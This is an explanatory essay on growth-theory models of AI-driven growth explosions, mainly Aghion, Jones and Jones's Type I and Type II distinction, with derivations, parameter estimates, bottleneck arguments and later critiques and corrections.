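# Type I and Type II growth explosions in Aghion, Jones and Jones

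## Two ways growth can explode

A growth explosion is a path on which an economy's growth rate keeps rising without settling. Economists discuss the idea mostly in connection with artificial intelligence, because machines that could both make goods and invent new technology might drive growth in a way that a limited human workforce cannot. Aghion, Jones and Jones divided growth explosions into two types in their 2017 working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which became a book chapter in 2019. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output exceeds every finite level before some finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

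The growth rate rises without limit in both types of explosion, but in Type II output becomes infinite at a definite date, beyond which the equations no longer define it. An economy on a Type I path may grow 50 percent in one year and 5,000 percent in some later year, but its output is finite in every year. An economy whose growth climbs from 2 percent to 20 percent and then stays there is on neither path. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the models, keep that case separate from both explosions and give the Industrial Revolution as its precedent, since world growth then rose from near zero to something over 2 percent a year.

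### One word for both

The two labels were needed because writers on the "technological singularity" had used the word "singularity" for both kinds of explosion. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a 1958 tribute, recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than people can, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term, among them accelerating change, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and a horizon past which nobody can predict. Infinite progress in finite time is one of the nine, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He adds that people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical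 one, and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Among economists, William Nordhaus had examined the prospect in detail in 2015, two years before the working paper.

In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues interpret the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who puts the singularity at around 2045, as expecting Type I. Depending on the writer, then, a predicted date can mark either the switch to ever-faster growth or the moment output becomes infinite.

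The reading of Vinge as Type II is the shakier of the two. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, mentions no infinite quantity. He writes of "an exponential runaway", but literal exponential growth has a constant rate and is neither type. The best support for Type II is his picture of intelligent machines creating still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". But shrinking intervals can have a finite or an infinite total, depending on how fast they shrink, and Vinge does not specify how fast.

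Kurzweil rules out a Type II explosion, but his writings differ on whether growth would be Type I. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he explains that his metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". In a passage reprinted by Big Think, he expects growth rates that look vertical but "will still be finite". The 2006 reply describes ordinary exponential growth, which is not Type I, but an earlier essay that Sandberg quotes has "the rate of exponential growth itself" growing exponentially, which is a clear Type I path.

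### The growth theory behind the definitions

A level is how much an economy produces in a year, and a growth rate is the percentage by which that level changes annually. At a steady 2 percent, the level doubles about every 35 years, so a country can become much richer while its growth rate stays constant. The United States came close to this, with growth that Charles Jones describes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) as stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to multiply the starting level about twentyfold.

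Nicholas Kaldor pointed out this stability in 1957, along with the roughly constant share of output that goes to wages, and economists have since built their growth models to reproduce both facts. Anyone who proposes a model in which growth explodes has to explain why it stayed so flat through a century and a half of mechanisation. But this constraint is weaker than it looks, because Trammell and Korinek find that the growth rate of world output per person clearly rose over five centuries. They conclude that near-constant growth is specific to particular countries in a particular period.

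Economists track the stock of machines and buildings, K, with one line of bookkeeping:

K̇ = sY − δK

The dot means change per year, Y is output, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is the share of the capital stock that wears out each year. With a fixed number of workers, growth from this process eventually stops. Suppose Y = K^(1/3)L^(2/3), where L is labour. Doubling the machines then raises output by only 26 percent but doubles the amount that wears out, so eventually all investment goes into replacing old machines.

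The fixed supply of labour is what causes the stall. If machines do every task, output is simply proportional to capital, Y = AK, and economists call this the AK model. Doubling the machines now doubles output, and the growth rate is sA − δ. With a saving rate of 20 percent, A at 0.35 and depreciation of 5 percent, that gives 2 percent a year, forever. An AK economy on its own does not explode. It does so if A, its productivity, keeps improving. When A rises at a rate g, Aghion and colleagues find that output grows at

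g + sA − δ

Because A compounds, the growth rate rises without limit. But A and output are both finite at every date, so this is the standard example of a Type I explosion.

A improves through ideas, which are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once. Every workshop can use the same lathe design, though each needs its own lathe. Doubling the workers and machines is therefore enough to double output with today's designs, and improving the designs as well more than doubles it. Aghion and colleagues, following Paul Romer's 1990 work, attribute their Type II result to these increasing returns, which take full effect once research runs on accumulable inputs, such as machines, which an economy can add to without limit.

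How fast researchers find new ideas also depends on existing ideas, and the parameter φ measures this effect. Existing discoveries speed up new ones when φ is positive and slow them down when it is negative, for example because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, the quantity that buyers use of it, relative to the other, rises by ε percent. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because people buy them in pairs whatever their prices. The elasticity is low between food and other goods, and high between factory goods and handmade goods. When ε is below 1, a scarce input limits total output even if other inputs are plentiful. This also explains Baumol's "cost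 disease", in which slowly improving sectors absorb a growing share of spending. When ε is exactly 1, known as the Cobb-Douglas case, each input is still necessary, but enough of one can offset a given shortage of another. When ε is above 1, production can do without one of them. Formulas often use ρ = (ε − 1)/ε instead, which is negative, zero or positive in the same three cases.

### The simplest equation that reaches infinity

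A single equation is enough to produce a Type II explosion:

Ȧ = cA^(1+φ), with φ above 0

Aghion and colleagues use this equation, with c set to 1, as a simplified model of an economy in which machines do all the research. The stock of ideas affects discovery in two ways. More ideas make the economy richer, so it can put more machines to work on research, which accounts for the 1 in the exponent. Existing ideas also directly help or hinder discovery, which accounts for the φ.

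Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^φ. At φ = 0 it is constant and the economy grows exponentially. Below zero it falls as ideas pile up: starting from A = 1 with c = 0.02 and φ = −0.5, the stock of ideas only quadruples in a century. With φ above zero, the growth rate rises with the level, and the higher growth rate raises the level faster. Growth that rises in this way might still be only Type I, so one has to solve the equation. Put everything that involves A on one side,

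A^−(1+φ) dA = c dt

and add up both sides from the starting date, when A equals A₀, to date t:

A₀^−φ − A^−φ = cφt

Rearranging gives

A(t) = (A₀^−φ − cφt)^(−1/φ)

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks by the same amount every year. As it approaches zero, A passes every finite value, and this happens at

t* = 1/(cφA₀^φ)

In the formula, cA₀^φ is the initial growth rate, so the time left to reach infinity is 1 divided by the product of φ and that rate. "Type II" describes only the shape of a path, so this time can be short or long. An economy that starts with 2 percent growth reaches infinity in 50 years if φ is 1, in 100 years if φ is 0.5, and in 5,000 years if φ is 0.01. In the last case, the level after a century would be about 7.5 times the starting level, compared with 7.4 times under constant 2 percent growth.

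A quantity can double infinitely often before a fixed date if its doubling times shrink fast enough. With φ at 0.5 and growth starting at 2 percent, the first four doublings take about 29, 21, 15 and 10 years. Each takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. Because this ratio is constant and below one, the doubling times have a finite sum, here 100 years. Doubling times also shrink on a Type I path. If the growth rate itself rises by 2 percent a year, the first four doublings take about 26, 17, 13 and 10 years, which is faster at first. But the later doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the quantity remains finite at every date.

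Equations of this family are older than the chapter, and some have nothing to do with AI. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people produce more technology, and more technology feeds more people; the growth of population then depends on its square, the same as φ = 1, and it too becomes infinite at a finite date. (Sandberg writes the whole exponent as φ, so the threshold that is 0 here is 1 in his paper.)

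The early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff applied the mathematics to machine intelligence in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He supposed that a community of computer scientists, partly human and partly artificial, grows as people spend money on computers. A larger community makes the cost of computing fall faster, and cheaper computing lets the same money buy a larger community. He assumed that a community of the original size would halve costs every four years. The community's growth again depends on the square of its size, and any steady spending, however small, drives it to infinity. If the yearly budget would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to a tenth of the human community, the community becomes infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, the wait only about doubles, to between 21 and 22 years.

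Solomonoff did not believe growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down near that point, and he named the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the assumption most likely to fail. He did expect the community to become at least 100 times larger over those 11 years. Sandberg quotes growth economists who are stricter, treating infinite knowledge in finite time as impossible and accepting only models that avoid it. Sandberg's answer seems better. An abstract model need not hold for all time, and one with a singularity may fit the present and near future well and stop applying only later. On that view, a Type II result describes how growth behaves as the predicted date approaches, until something missing from the equation takes over.

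### Three economies that start out alike

Suppose three economies all start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 2 percent a year. In the first, growth stays at 2 percent. In the second, a Type I case, the growth rate itself rises by 2 percent a year. An AK economy behaves exactly like this if its productivity improves by 2 percent and 2 percent of its capital wears out each year. The third follows the Type II equation with φ = 0.5 and c = 0.02.

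| Path | Level at year 50 | Level at year 90 | Level at year 99 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 2.7 | 6 | 7 | Doubles about every 35 years |
| Type I | 5.6 | 156 | 514 | Finite at every date |
| Type II | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | Infinite at year 100 |

The Type I economy is ahead at year 50 and still ahead at year 90, when the Type II economy has only a tenth of its time left before output becomes infinite. The Type II economy overtakes it between years 93 and 94. Its growth rate catches up somewhat earlier. At year 50 the Type I economy is growing at 5.4 percent and the Type II economy at 4 percent, and near year 80 both are growing at about 10 percent. By year 99 the rates are about 15 percent and 200 percent.

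An economist who compared the two economies at mid-century, by level or by growth rate, would probably pick the wrong one as heading for infinity. A better test is how quickly the growth rate itself is rising. On the Type I path it always rises by 2 percent a year, while on the Type II path it rises faster as growth increases, by 1 percent a year at the start, 2 percent at year 50 and 10 percent at year 90. This difference would be very hard to see early on in real statistics. After ten years the two economies would be growing at 2.4 and 2.2 percent, and an ordinary recession changes growth by far more than that gap.

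## How to tell which kind of explosion a model produces

A reader can classify a growth model by checking first whether machines do every task in making goods, and then whether they take any part in research. If people still do some of the work of making goods while machines do some of the research, the strength of the feedback between capital and ideas also matters.

| Who makes goods | Who finds ideas | Result |
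|---|---|---|
| Machines alone | People alone | Type I |
| Machines alone | Machines, with or without people | Type II |
| People, with or without machines | People alone | No explosion |
| People, with or without machines | Machines, with or without people | Type II if the feedback is strong enough |

The table assumes a constant population and technology that can improve without limit. Where people and machines share the tasks, it also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, because with a lower elasticity the tasks left to people limit growth much more. The chapter by Aghion and colleagues has a worked example for each main case.

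### Machines make all the goods

In Example 1, machines take over every goods-producing task on some date, and technology, A, improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. The economy then becomes an AK economy whose growth rate rises with A, so the explosion is Type I.

Steady improvement in A is a stronger assumption than the result needs. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, an open review commissioned by The Unjournal, pointed out that a constant number of human researchers is enough. If each discovery makes the next one harder, A grows more slowly than an exponential, but it still grows without bound, and the growth rate of output rises with it.

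A Type I explosion can be very gradual. With a saving rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent, φ at −2, and a technology level A that starts at 0.35 and initially grows at 1 percent a year, output growth rises from 3 percent a year to 6.4 percent after a century and about 16 percent after 900 years. If technology has a ceiling, A levels off, growth settles at a constant rate, and neither type of explosion occurs.

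### Machines do all the research

Example 2 reverses the roles. People make all the goods, so Y = AL, and machines do all the research:

Ȧ = KA^φ

The one-line equation for a Type II explosion was a simplification of this economy, with A standing in for K. To treat capital properly, write both growth rates, leaving out depreciation and choosing units so that sL = 1:

Ȧ/A = (K/A) × A^φ

K̇/K = A/K

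The product of the growth rates of ideas and capital is A^φ, because capital cancels. Ideas must eventually grow faster than capital. If the two grew at the same rate, A/K would be constant, and so would the growth rate of capital. But the first equation would then make the growth rate of ideas rise, which is a contradiction. The square of the growth rate of ideas is therefore larger than A^φ, so the growth rate is larger than A^(φ/2). This is the blow-up equation with φ/2 in place of φ, so the explosion is Type II whenever φ is above 0.

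With the halved exponent, the full model takes about twice as long to reach infinity as the one-line version from the same initial growth of ideas, because machines take time to accumulate. Growth is constant at φ = 0 and declines over time when φ is below 0.

### Machines do part of both

In Example 3 people keep a role in both activities:

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

Ȧ = K^β S^λ A^φ

Here S is the number of human researchers, which stays constant, and λ measures how much they contribute. Machines do a share α of the goods tasks and a share β of the research tasks. The explosion is Type II if the loop gain is above 1:

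γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)]

The first bracket measures how much capital an improvement in ideas eventually supports. A 1 percent rise in A directly raises output by σ percent. People invest part of the extra output in machines, which produce more output and so more machines, and these rounds add up to σ/(1 − α) percent more capital. The second bracket measures the effect of capital on ideas. A 1 percent rise in capital eventually raises the stock of ideas by β/(1 − φ) percent, which is small if ideas quickly get harder to find. If the capital supported by a 1 percent rise in ideas raises ideas by more than another 1 percent, each increase in ideas leads to a larger one.

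Example 2 is a special case of this formula. People make all the goods (α = 0), machines do all the research (β = 1), and σ = 1, so γ = 1/(1 − φ). For φ below 1, γ exceeds 1 exactly when φ is positive. The formula doesn't cover Example 1, because it becomes zero divided by zero when α = 1 and β = 0, so the question about goods has to come first.

In Example 3, growth fades towards zero if γ is below 1, is constant if γ is exactly 1, and is a Type II explosion if γ is above 1. As the automated shares rise, the economy therefore moves from fading growth to a Type II explosion without passing through a Type I range.

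Suppose σ is 1 and machines do the same share of tasks, weighted by economic importance, in goods and research. Then γ is above 1 when that share exceeds (1 − φ)/(2 − φ), which is 1/3 at φ = 0.5 and 3/4 at φ = −2. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, α, the machines' share of goods tasks, equals capital's share of income, which Trammell and Korinek put at about a third today. With α at 1/3 and φ at −2, even fully automated research gives a γ of only 0.5. Research automation could cause an explosion in that economy only if machines also did more than two thirds of the goods tasks.

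### When ideas get harder to find

A φ of −2 may look extreme, but it is close to the best-known estimate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of research effort with the growth it produced. They found that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, they calculated that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. Productivity grows at about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity falls by about 5 percent, and from the ratio of the two they estimated 1 − φ at 3.4. That makes φ about −2.4. (They write 1 − φ as β, which has nothing to do with the automated share of research.)

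The estimates vary widely between industries. Chips have needed a fast-growing research workforce, but they have improved by 35 percent a year, so each unit of progress has made the next only slightly harder. For the whole economy, Trammell and Korinek round the published estimate to a φ of about −2. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that part of the apparent decline in research productivity came from less able people entering research as the profession grew. Correcting for this brings φ to about −0.7. An AI developer could avoid this drop in average ability by running many copies of its best system.

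| φ | Basis | Share of tasks needed for Type II |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Semiconductors | 17% |
| 0.5 | Illustration in the chapter | 33% |
| 0 | Past ideas neither help nor hinder | 50% |
| −0.7 | Whole economy, corrected for researcher ability | 63% |
| −2 | Whole economy, rounded | 75% |
| −2.4 | Whole economy, 2017 version | 77% |
| −6.2 | Corn, highest estimate | 88% |

These conversions assume that doubling research effort doubles the flow of ideas. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the required shares stay the same, because γ depends only on the returns to research effort divided by 1 − φ, and the data determine this ratio.

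Aghion, Jones and Jones raise falling research productivity as an objection to explosive growth and give two possible reasons for it. People may need ever longer training to reach the frontier of knowledge, a limit that a machine might escape by absorbing far more of the existing literature. Or researchers may have "fished out" the easy discoveries, in which case AI helps them search but, they write, "would not change what is in the pond". A φ estimated from human researchers is probably too pessimistic about machines if the first reason dominates, and about right if the second does.

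Trammell replies that once machines do everything in both goods production and research, growth is Type II whatever the value of φ, that is, however fast ideas get harder to find. He complains that this could have been the chapter's headline result and that it is "not even quite stated".

A few lines of algebra confirm it. With full automation and no depreciation, K̇ = sAK and Ȧ = KA^φ. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

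dK/dA = sA^(1−φ)

Adding this up gives K = sA^(2−φ)/(2 − φ), plus a constant that soon ceases to matter. Put that back into the equation for ideas, and φ drops out of the exponent:

Ȧ ≈ [s/(2 − φ)] × A²

The growth of ideas depends on the square of their level whether φ is 0.5 or −10. A lower φ only makes the coefficient smaller and the explosion later. If the constant is zero and capital starts out growing at 7 percent a year, output becomes infinite after about 57 years with φ at −2, and after about 171 years with φ at −10. Trammell and Korinek find that, with full automation of goods, the result is the same even if machines do only part of the research, as long as capital has a positive share in it.

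γ can exceed 1 even when natural resources limit automation. If land and minerals keep a fixed 5 percent share of income, machines can account for at most 95 percent of production. With φ at −2 and σ at 1, γ is still above 1 as long as machines do more than 15 percent of the research.

The form of the research equation is a more serious weakness. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which experiments have to run one after another, so adding researchers, human or artificial, cannot raise the growth rate of ideas above some maximum. If that maximum is fixed, fully automating goods and research produces a Type I explosion. Bloom and colleagues do not settle which equation is right. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell worries that researchers in the effective altruism movement rely too heavily on the view that steady growth requires ever more research effort.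 The evidence also fits a world in which the number of products grows with the population, and entrepreneurs abandon a product for a new one when it becomes too hard to improve.

### What if people save less?

All of these results assume that people invest a constant share s of output. If s is positive, its size affects the speed of an explosion but not its type. In *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023), also for The Unjournal, the economist Seth Benzell considered the chapter's main omission to be that it does not let s vary. He argued that neither of the standard ways of modelling households supports a fixed rate. In his work with co-authors, young people save out of their wages and retired people spend what they have. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so saving falls, in some cases by enough to leave later generations poorer than they would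 have been without the technology.

The criticism applies most directly to economies where machines make all the goods. Wages are then a vanishing share of income, so if only wage earners saved, there would be almost no saving to pay for new machines. Trammell and Korinek argue that, under the usual assumptions about investors, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, because the return on capital rises with A and makes postponing consumption more rewarding. The exception is when people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. Their argument is convincing for investors who hold capital for the long run or leave it to their heirs, but less so for Benzell's retirees, who spend everything. Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital currently save more than people who live off wages, which would push saving up. Aghion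 and colleagues told the two reviewers that they agreed with all their points.

### The faulty proof of Example 3

The condition γ > 1 is correct, but Aghion and colleagues' proof of it, published in 2017 and reprinted in 2019, is incorrect. They multiplied the two growth rates together, as in Example 2. Capital does not cancel in Example 3, so they assumed that ideas grow faster than capital and replaced the remaining powers of K with powers of A. Finally, they combined the exponents and wrote the total as γ − 1.

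The exponents sum to σ + α + β + φ − 3, not γ − 1. If α, β and φ are all 0.5 and σ is 1, for example, γ − 1 is 1 but the sum is −0.5. The proof needs a lower bound on growth that rises with A, and a negative exponent makes the bound fall as A rises.

Trammell found the mistake and wrote a correct proof, which Jones credits in the margin of his corrected copy of the chapter. A shortcut in Trammell and Korinek's survey shows where γ comes from. If capital stays proportional to output, K is proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)). Substituting this into the research equation makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to A^((1−φ)(γ−1)), which rises with A exactly when γ is above 1. The shortcut is not a proof, because output grows faster than the capital stock during an explosion, so the two do not stay proportional.

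Jones thought a neater proof must exist, and used the problem to test AI models. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) includes the answer that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him on 13 December 2025. His prompt already defined γ and stated that a singularity occurs when γ is above 1, so the model had to prove a known condition.

The proof starts by replacing capital and ideas with

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

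This removes each variable's diminishing returns from its own equation. Without depreciation, what remains is

k̇ = c₁a^n and ȧ = c₂k^m

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, n = σ/(1 − φ) and m = β/(1 − α). The product of m and n is γ. Differentiating the second equation, using the first to eliminate k, and integrating gives a single inequality that holds once a is large:

ȧ ≥ Ca^η, with η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

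The time a takes to reach infinity is then at most the integral of 1/(Ca^η), which is finite if η > 1. For η to be above 1, we need m(n + 1) > m + 1, which simplifies to mn > 1, or γ > 1.

ChatGPT dealt with depreciation only in a short remark, but the reasoning is sound. Depreciation can delay the explosion but not prevent it, because ideas in this model never wear out. *a* therefore keeps rising, and the investment it generates eventually exceeds the loss of old machines.

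### Common errors

Growth that rises to a new constant rate is neither type of explosion, though people often call any acceleration a singularity. For example, if technology improves at 1.33 percent a year and machines go from doing a third of goods tasks to doing half, long-run growth rises from 2 percent to about 2.7 percent and stays there. Automating research can have the same kind of effect when the population is growing. Using the rounded estimate from Bloom and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek calculate that this automation would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

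When γ is exactly 1, the economy grows at a constant rate in the long run, so it is also a mistake to call this case explosive. When γ is slightly above 1, the economy is on a Type II path, but its growth may not look unusual for a very long time. Suppose φ is −2, ideas initially grow at 2 percent a year, and machines do 76 percent of both kinds of task. Ignoring depreciation, output would become infinite after roughly 1,250 years. If machines did 90 percent of the tasks, it would take about 83 years.

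A negative φ rules out an explosion in Example 2, where people make all the goods, but not in general. If machines do 80 percent of the tasks in both goods production and research, an explosion is still possible with a φ of −2, because γ is 1.33.

The value of γ can change over time. The chapter takes the automated shares as given, and Trammell objects that automation is itself presumably a product of research. If new ideas let machines take over more tasks, α and β rise, and γ can go from below 1 to above 1.

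## How to test whether bottlenecks prevent an explosion

The condition γ > 1 applies only when ε is exactly 1. When ε is below 1, a few essential tasks that never improve can hold back the whole economy. The test for whether they prevent an explosion is whether there is a ceiling on the output of the tasks that machines cannot do, or cannot do any better. If there is, total output has a ceiling too, which rules out both types of explosion. The ceiling on total output may still be very high, and the economy may approach it quickly or slowly.

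### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farms and factories became far more productive, their prices fell, and people spent a growing share of their income on services, where productivity had grown much less. This shift limits growth because the growth rate of total output is an average of the growth rates of individual tasks, weighted by spending. As spending moves to the slow tasks, the average falls towards their growth rate.

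Suppose ε is 0.5, and output in 90 percent of tasks grows by 10 percent a year while the rest do not improve. If all tasks start out equal, the economy initially grows at 9 percent a year. After 24 years, output in the fast tasks is ten times as large, but they account for 47 percent of spending and growth has fallen to 4.7 percent. After another 24 years, growth is below 1 percent.

Computing has followed the pattern expected from bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues note that machines became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) found that the share of US business income paid to computers rose to 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3 percent. Computing power became so cheap that businesses spend a smaller share of income on it, even though they use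 vastly more.

### How high is the ceiling?

When ε is 0.5 (ρ = −1), total output is the harmonic mean of the task outputs:

Y = 1 / (average of 1/X over all tasks)

If every task starts with an output X of 1, total output Y is also 1. If 90 percent of the tasks then become infinitely productive, 1/X falls to zero for those tasks, the average of 1/X across all tasks falls to 0.1, and Y rises to 10. If all the workers then move to the remaining tasks, each of these has ten times as many workers, so the average falls to 0.01 and Y rises to 100. Y then stops growing unless the remaining tasks improve.

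In general, making a share m of the tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by (1/(1 − m))^(ε/(1−ε)) if workers stay in their current tasks, and by (1/(1 − m))^(1/(1−ε)) if those in the affected tasks all move to the remaining ones. The result depends heavily on ε, as this table for m = 90 percent shows.

| ε | Workers stay put | All workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
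| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

A hundredfold increase over 20 years would mean average growth of about 26 percent a year. So a bottleneck can rule out a singularity and still permit growth that most people would call explosive.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula for workers who don't change jobs to a case where AI becomes infinitely productive at all the cognitive work that could be done remotely, which they put at a third of GDP. With ε at 0.3, output rises by less than 20 percent. But if the freed workers and machines could do the remaining jobs equally well, the gain would be about 78 percent. The true figure is probably in between, since some office workers could retrain as nurses or electricians, but not all of them and not immediately.

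### Automating almost everything

These ceilings assume that automation stops at some share of tasks. Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy where machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do each year, so m approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

At ρ = −1, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives steady long-run growth of 2 percent. Half of this growth comes from having fewer tasks that limit output, and half from concentrating the same workers on the tasks that remain. These two effects also produced the hundredfold gain above. At this pace, the economy takes 230 years to automate 90 percent of its tasks. Capital's share of income settles at about a third, so workers still earn about two thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero.

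In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues mention an exception that they credit to the economist Pascual Restrepo. If automation is too fast relative to investment, machines become the scarce input. Capital's share of income then approaches 100 percent, and the economy becomes an AK economy, which can grow no faster than sA − δ. With A at 1, a saving rate (s) of 20 percent and depreciation (δ) of 5 percent, that limit is 15 percent a year, and the economy reaches it when it automates 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks annually.

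Both results require A to be constant, so automation is the only kind of technical progress. In another of the chapter's simulations, A also improves by 2 percent a year, and automation is just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth then rises at an increasing rate for 150 years, until the simulation halts automation. So growth can accelerate even when ε is below 1, if the tasks left to people keep being automated.

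Research can have bottlenecks of its own. In Jones's example, computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. When ε is below 1 in research and φ is below 1, automating more research tasks just once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Automating 1 percent of the remaining research tasks every year can sustain growth with a constant number of researchers if φ is above zero. For example, growth is 4 percent a year if ρ is −1 and φ is 0.5. If φ is zero or below, the stock of machines grows too slowly to equip all the newly automated research, and growth fades.

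### Self-improving AI and physical work

Many predictions of a singularity start with an AI that improves itself, and automation of the wider economy comes later. Example 4 in the chapter covers this case by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones, each with its own productivity:

Ȧ_cog = A_cog^(1+φ)

Ȧ_phys = A_cog^ω × F(K, L)

The first equation is the simple Type II equation applied to intelligence alone, so intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above 0. But if physical tasks are essential and do not improve, output rises only to a ceiling, as in the worked example. For output to explode, the AI must also speed up progress in physical tasks. The exponent ω measures how strongly it does this, and F is the contribution of capital and labour.

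With capital and labour held fixed, physical productivity becomes infinite only if ω is at least as large as φ. Aghion and colleagues conclude that it explodes along with intelligence whenever ω is above 0, but that condition is too weak. If φ is 1, intelligence is 1/T when T years remain before it becomes infinite. With ω at 0.5, physical productivity then rises at a rate proportional to 1/√T. This rate becomes infinite, but the total improvement over the final 25 years is only 10 units (with F at 1). If ω is 1, the total improvement is infinite.

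Physical laws may also stop the improvement. Under Carnot's theorem, for example, a power plant that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 20°C can turn at most 66 percent of that heat into useful work, whatever its design. If a task with such a limit is essential, raising productivity elsewhere to infinity does not produce a singularity.

Output can keep growing after efficiency reaches its limit, because an economy can build more power plants. If machines do all the remaining tasks and their productivity is fixed, the economy becomes an AK economy with steady growth. Output has a ceiling only if some essential input, such as land or energy, is limited in quantity.

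### Can innovation destroy its own reward?

In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues suggest that very fast innovation could end growth by removing the incentive to do research. In their model, each new technology arrives in two steps. First a general-purpose technology appears without anyone paying for research, and then human researchers invent a product that uses it. The inventor earns monopoly profits until a better product replaces theirs. Aghion and colleagues argue that if AI made the first step instantaneous, products would replace each other so quickly that human research would no longer be profitable.

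The appendix's equations do not support this conclusion. An inventor keeps earning profits after the next general-purpose technology arrives, and loses them only when somebody finishes the next product. That second step still takes human researchers time. If the first step is instantaneous, the equations reduce to those of the ordinary one-step model, in which research can remain profitable and growth can continue.

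Aghion and colleagues add two qualifications. If machines can also do the second step, growth can again be explosive. And if speeding up the first step costs money, nobody will pay to make it instantaneous once the human research that depends on it has stopped. Of the bottlenecks in the chapter, this one gives the weakest reason to rule out an explosion.

### What past automation implies

Bottlenecks could delay an explosion by years or by centuries, depending on how fast the economy removes them. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure that speed for the United States. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do.

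They estimate that in private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the economy's productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the old tasks, which would have accounted for a shrinking share of income.

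The least reliable input is the share of tasks that machines do, which official statistics do not record. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and then estimate, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far each was automated. The average for private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

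If the true rate was half that, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the evidence that automation drove growth disappears. Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise to calculate margins of error. The instructions also contain at least one mistake: those for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

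They then use these estimates to simulate the future, with ε at 0.3, φ at −2, and automation that speeds up as ideas accumulate. In the March 2026 draft, if AI follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. They run the simulation with full automation, with 3 percent of tasks permanently left to people, and with a human share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so economists might not be able to tell from decades of growth data whether a bottleneck is permanent.

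If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry did, growth is close to 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

For the case in which the human share shrinks towards zero, Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback that, like γ, implies an explosion when it exceeds 1. It is 2.06 in the computer scenario and 0.95 if past patterns continue. The second figure is too close to 1 to tell whether growth would explode. In their approximate formula, raising the automation rate from 1.7 percent to 1.75 percent would be enough to reach the threshold, and the January draft had put the measure above 1. The projected slow growth over the next few decades is less sensitive, since the extra income in 2060 fell only from 19 percent to 13 percent between the two drafts.

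Jones and Tonetti released another version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026, and the numbers have continued to change. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, already cites 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes a newer result about tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making them ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68 percent. If workers don't move between tasks, a 68 percent loss fits an ε of about 0.2, while an ε of 0.3 would give a loss of 39 percent. The newer calculation therefore seems to assume tighter bottlenecks than the March draft.

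### Why another model explodes within six years

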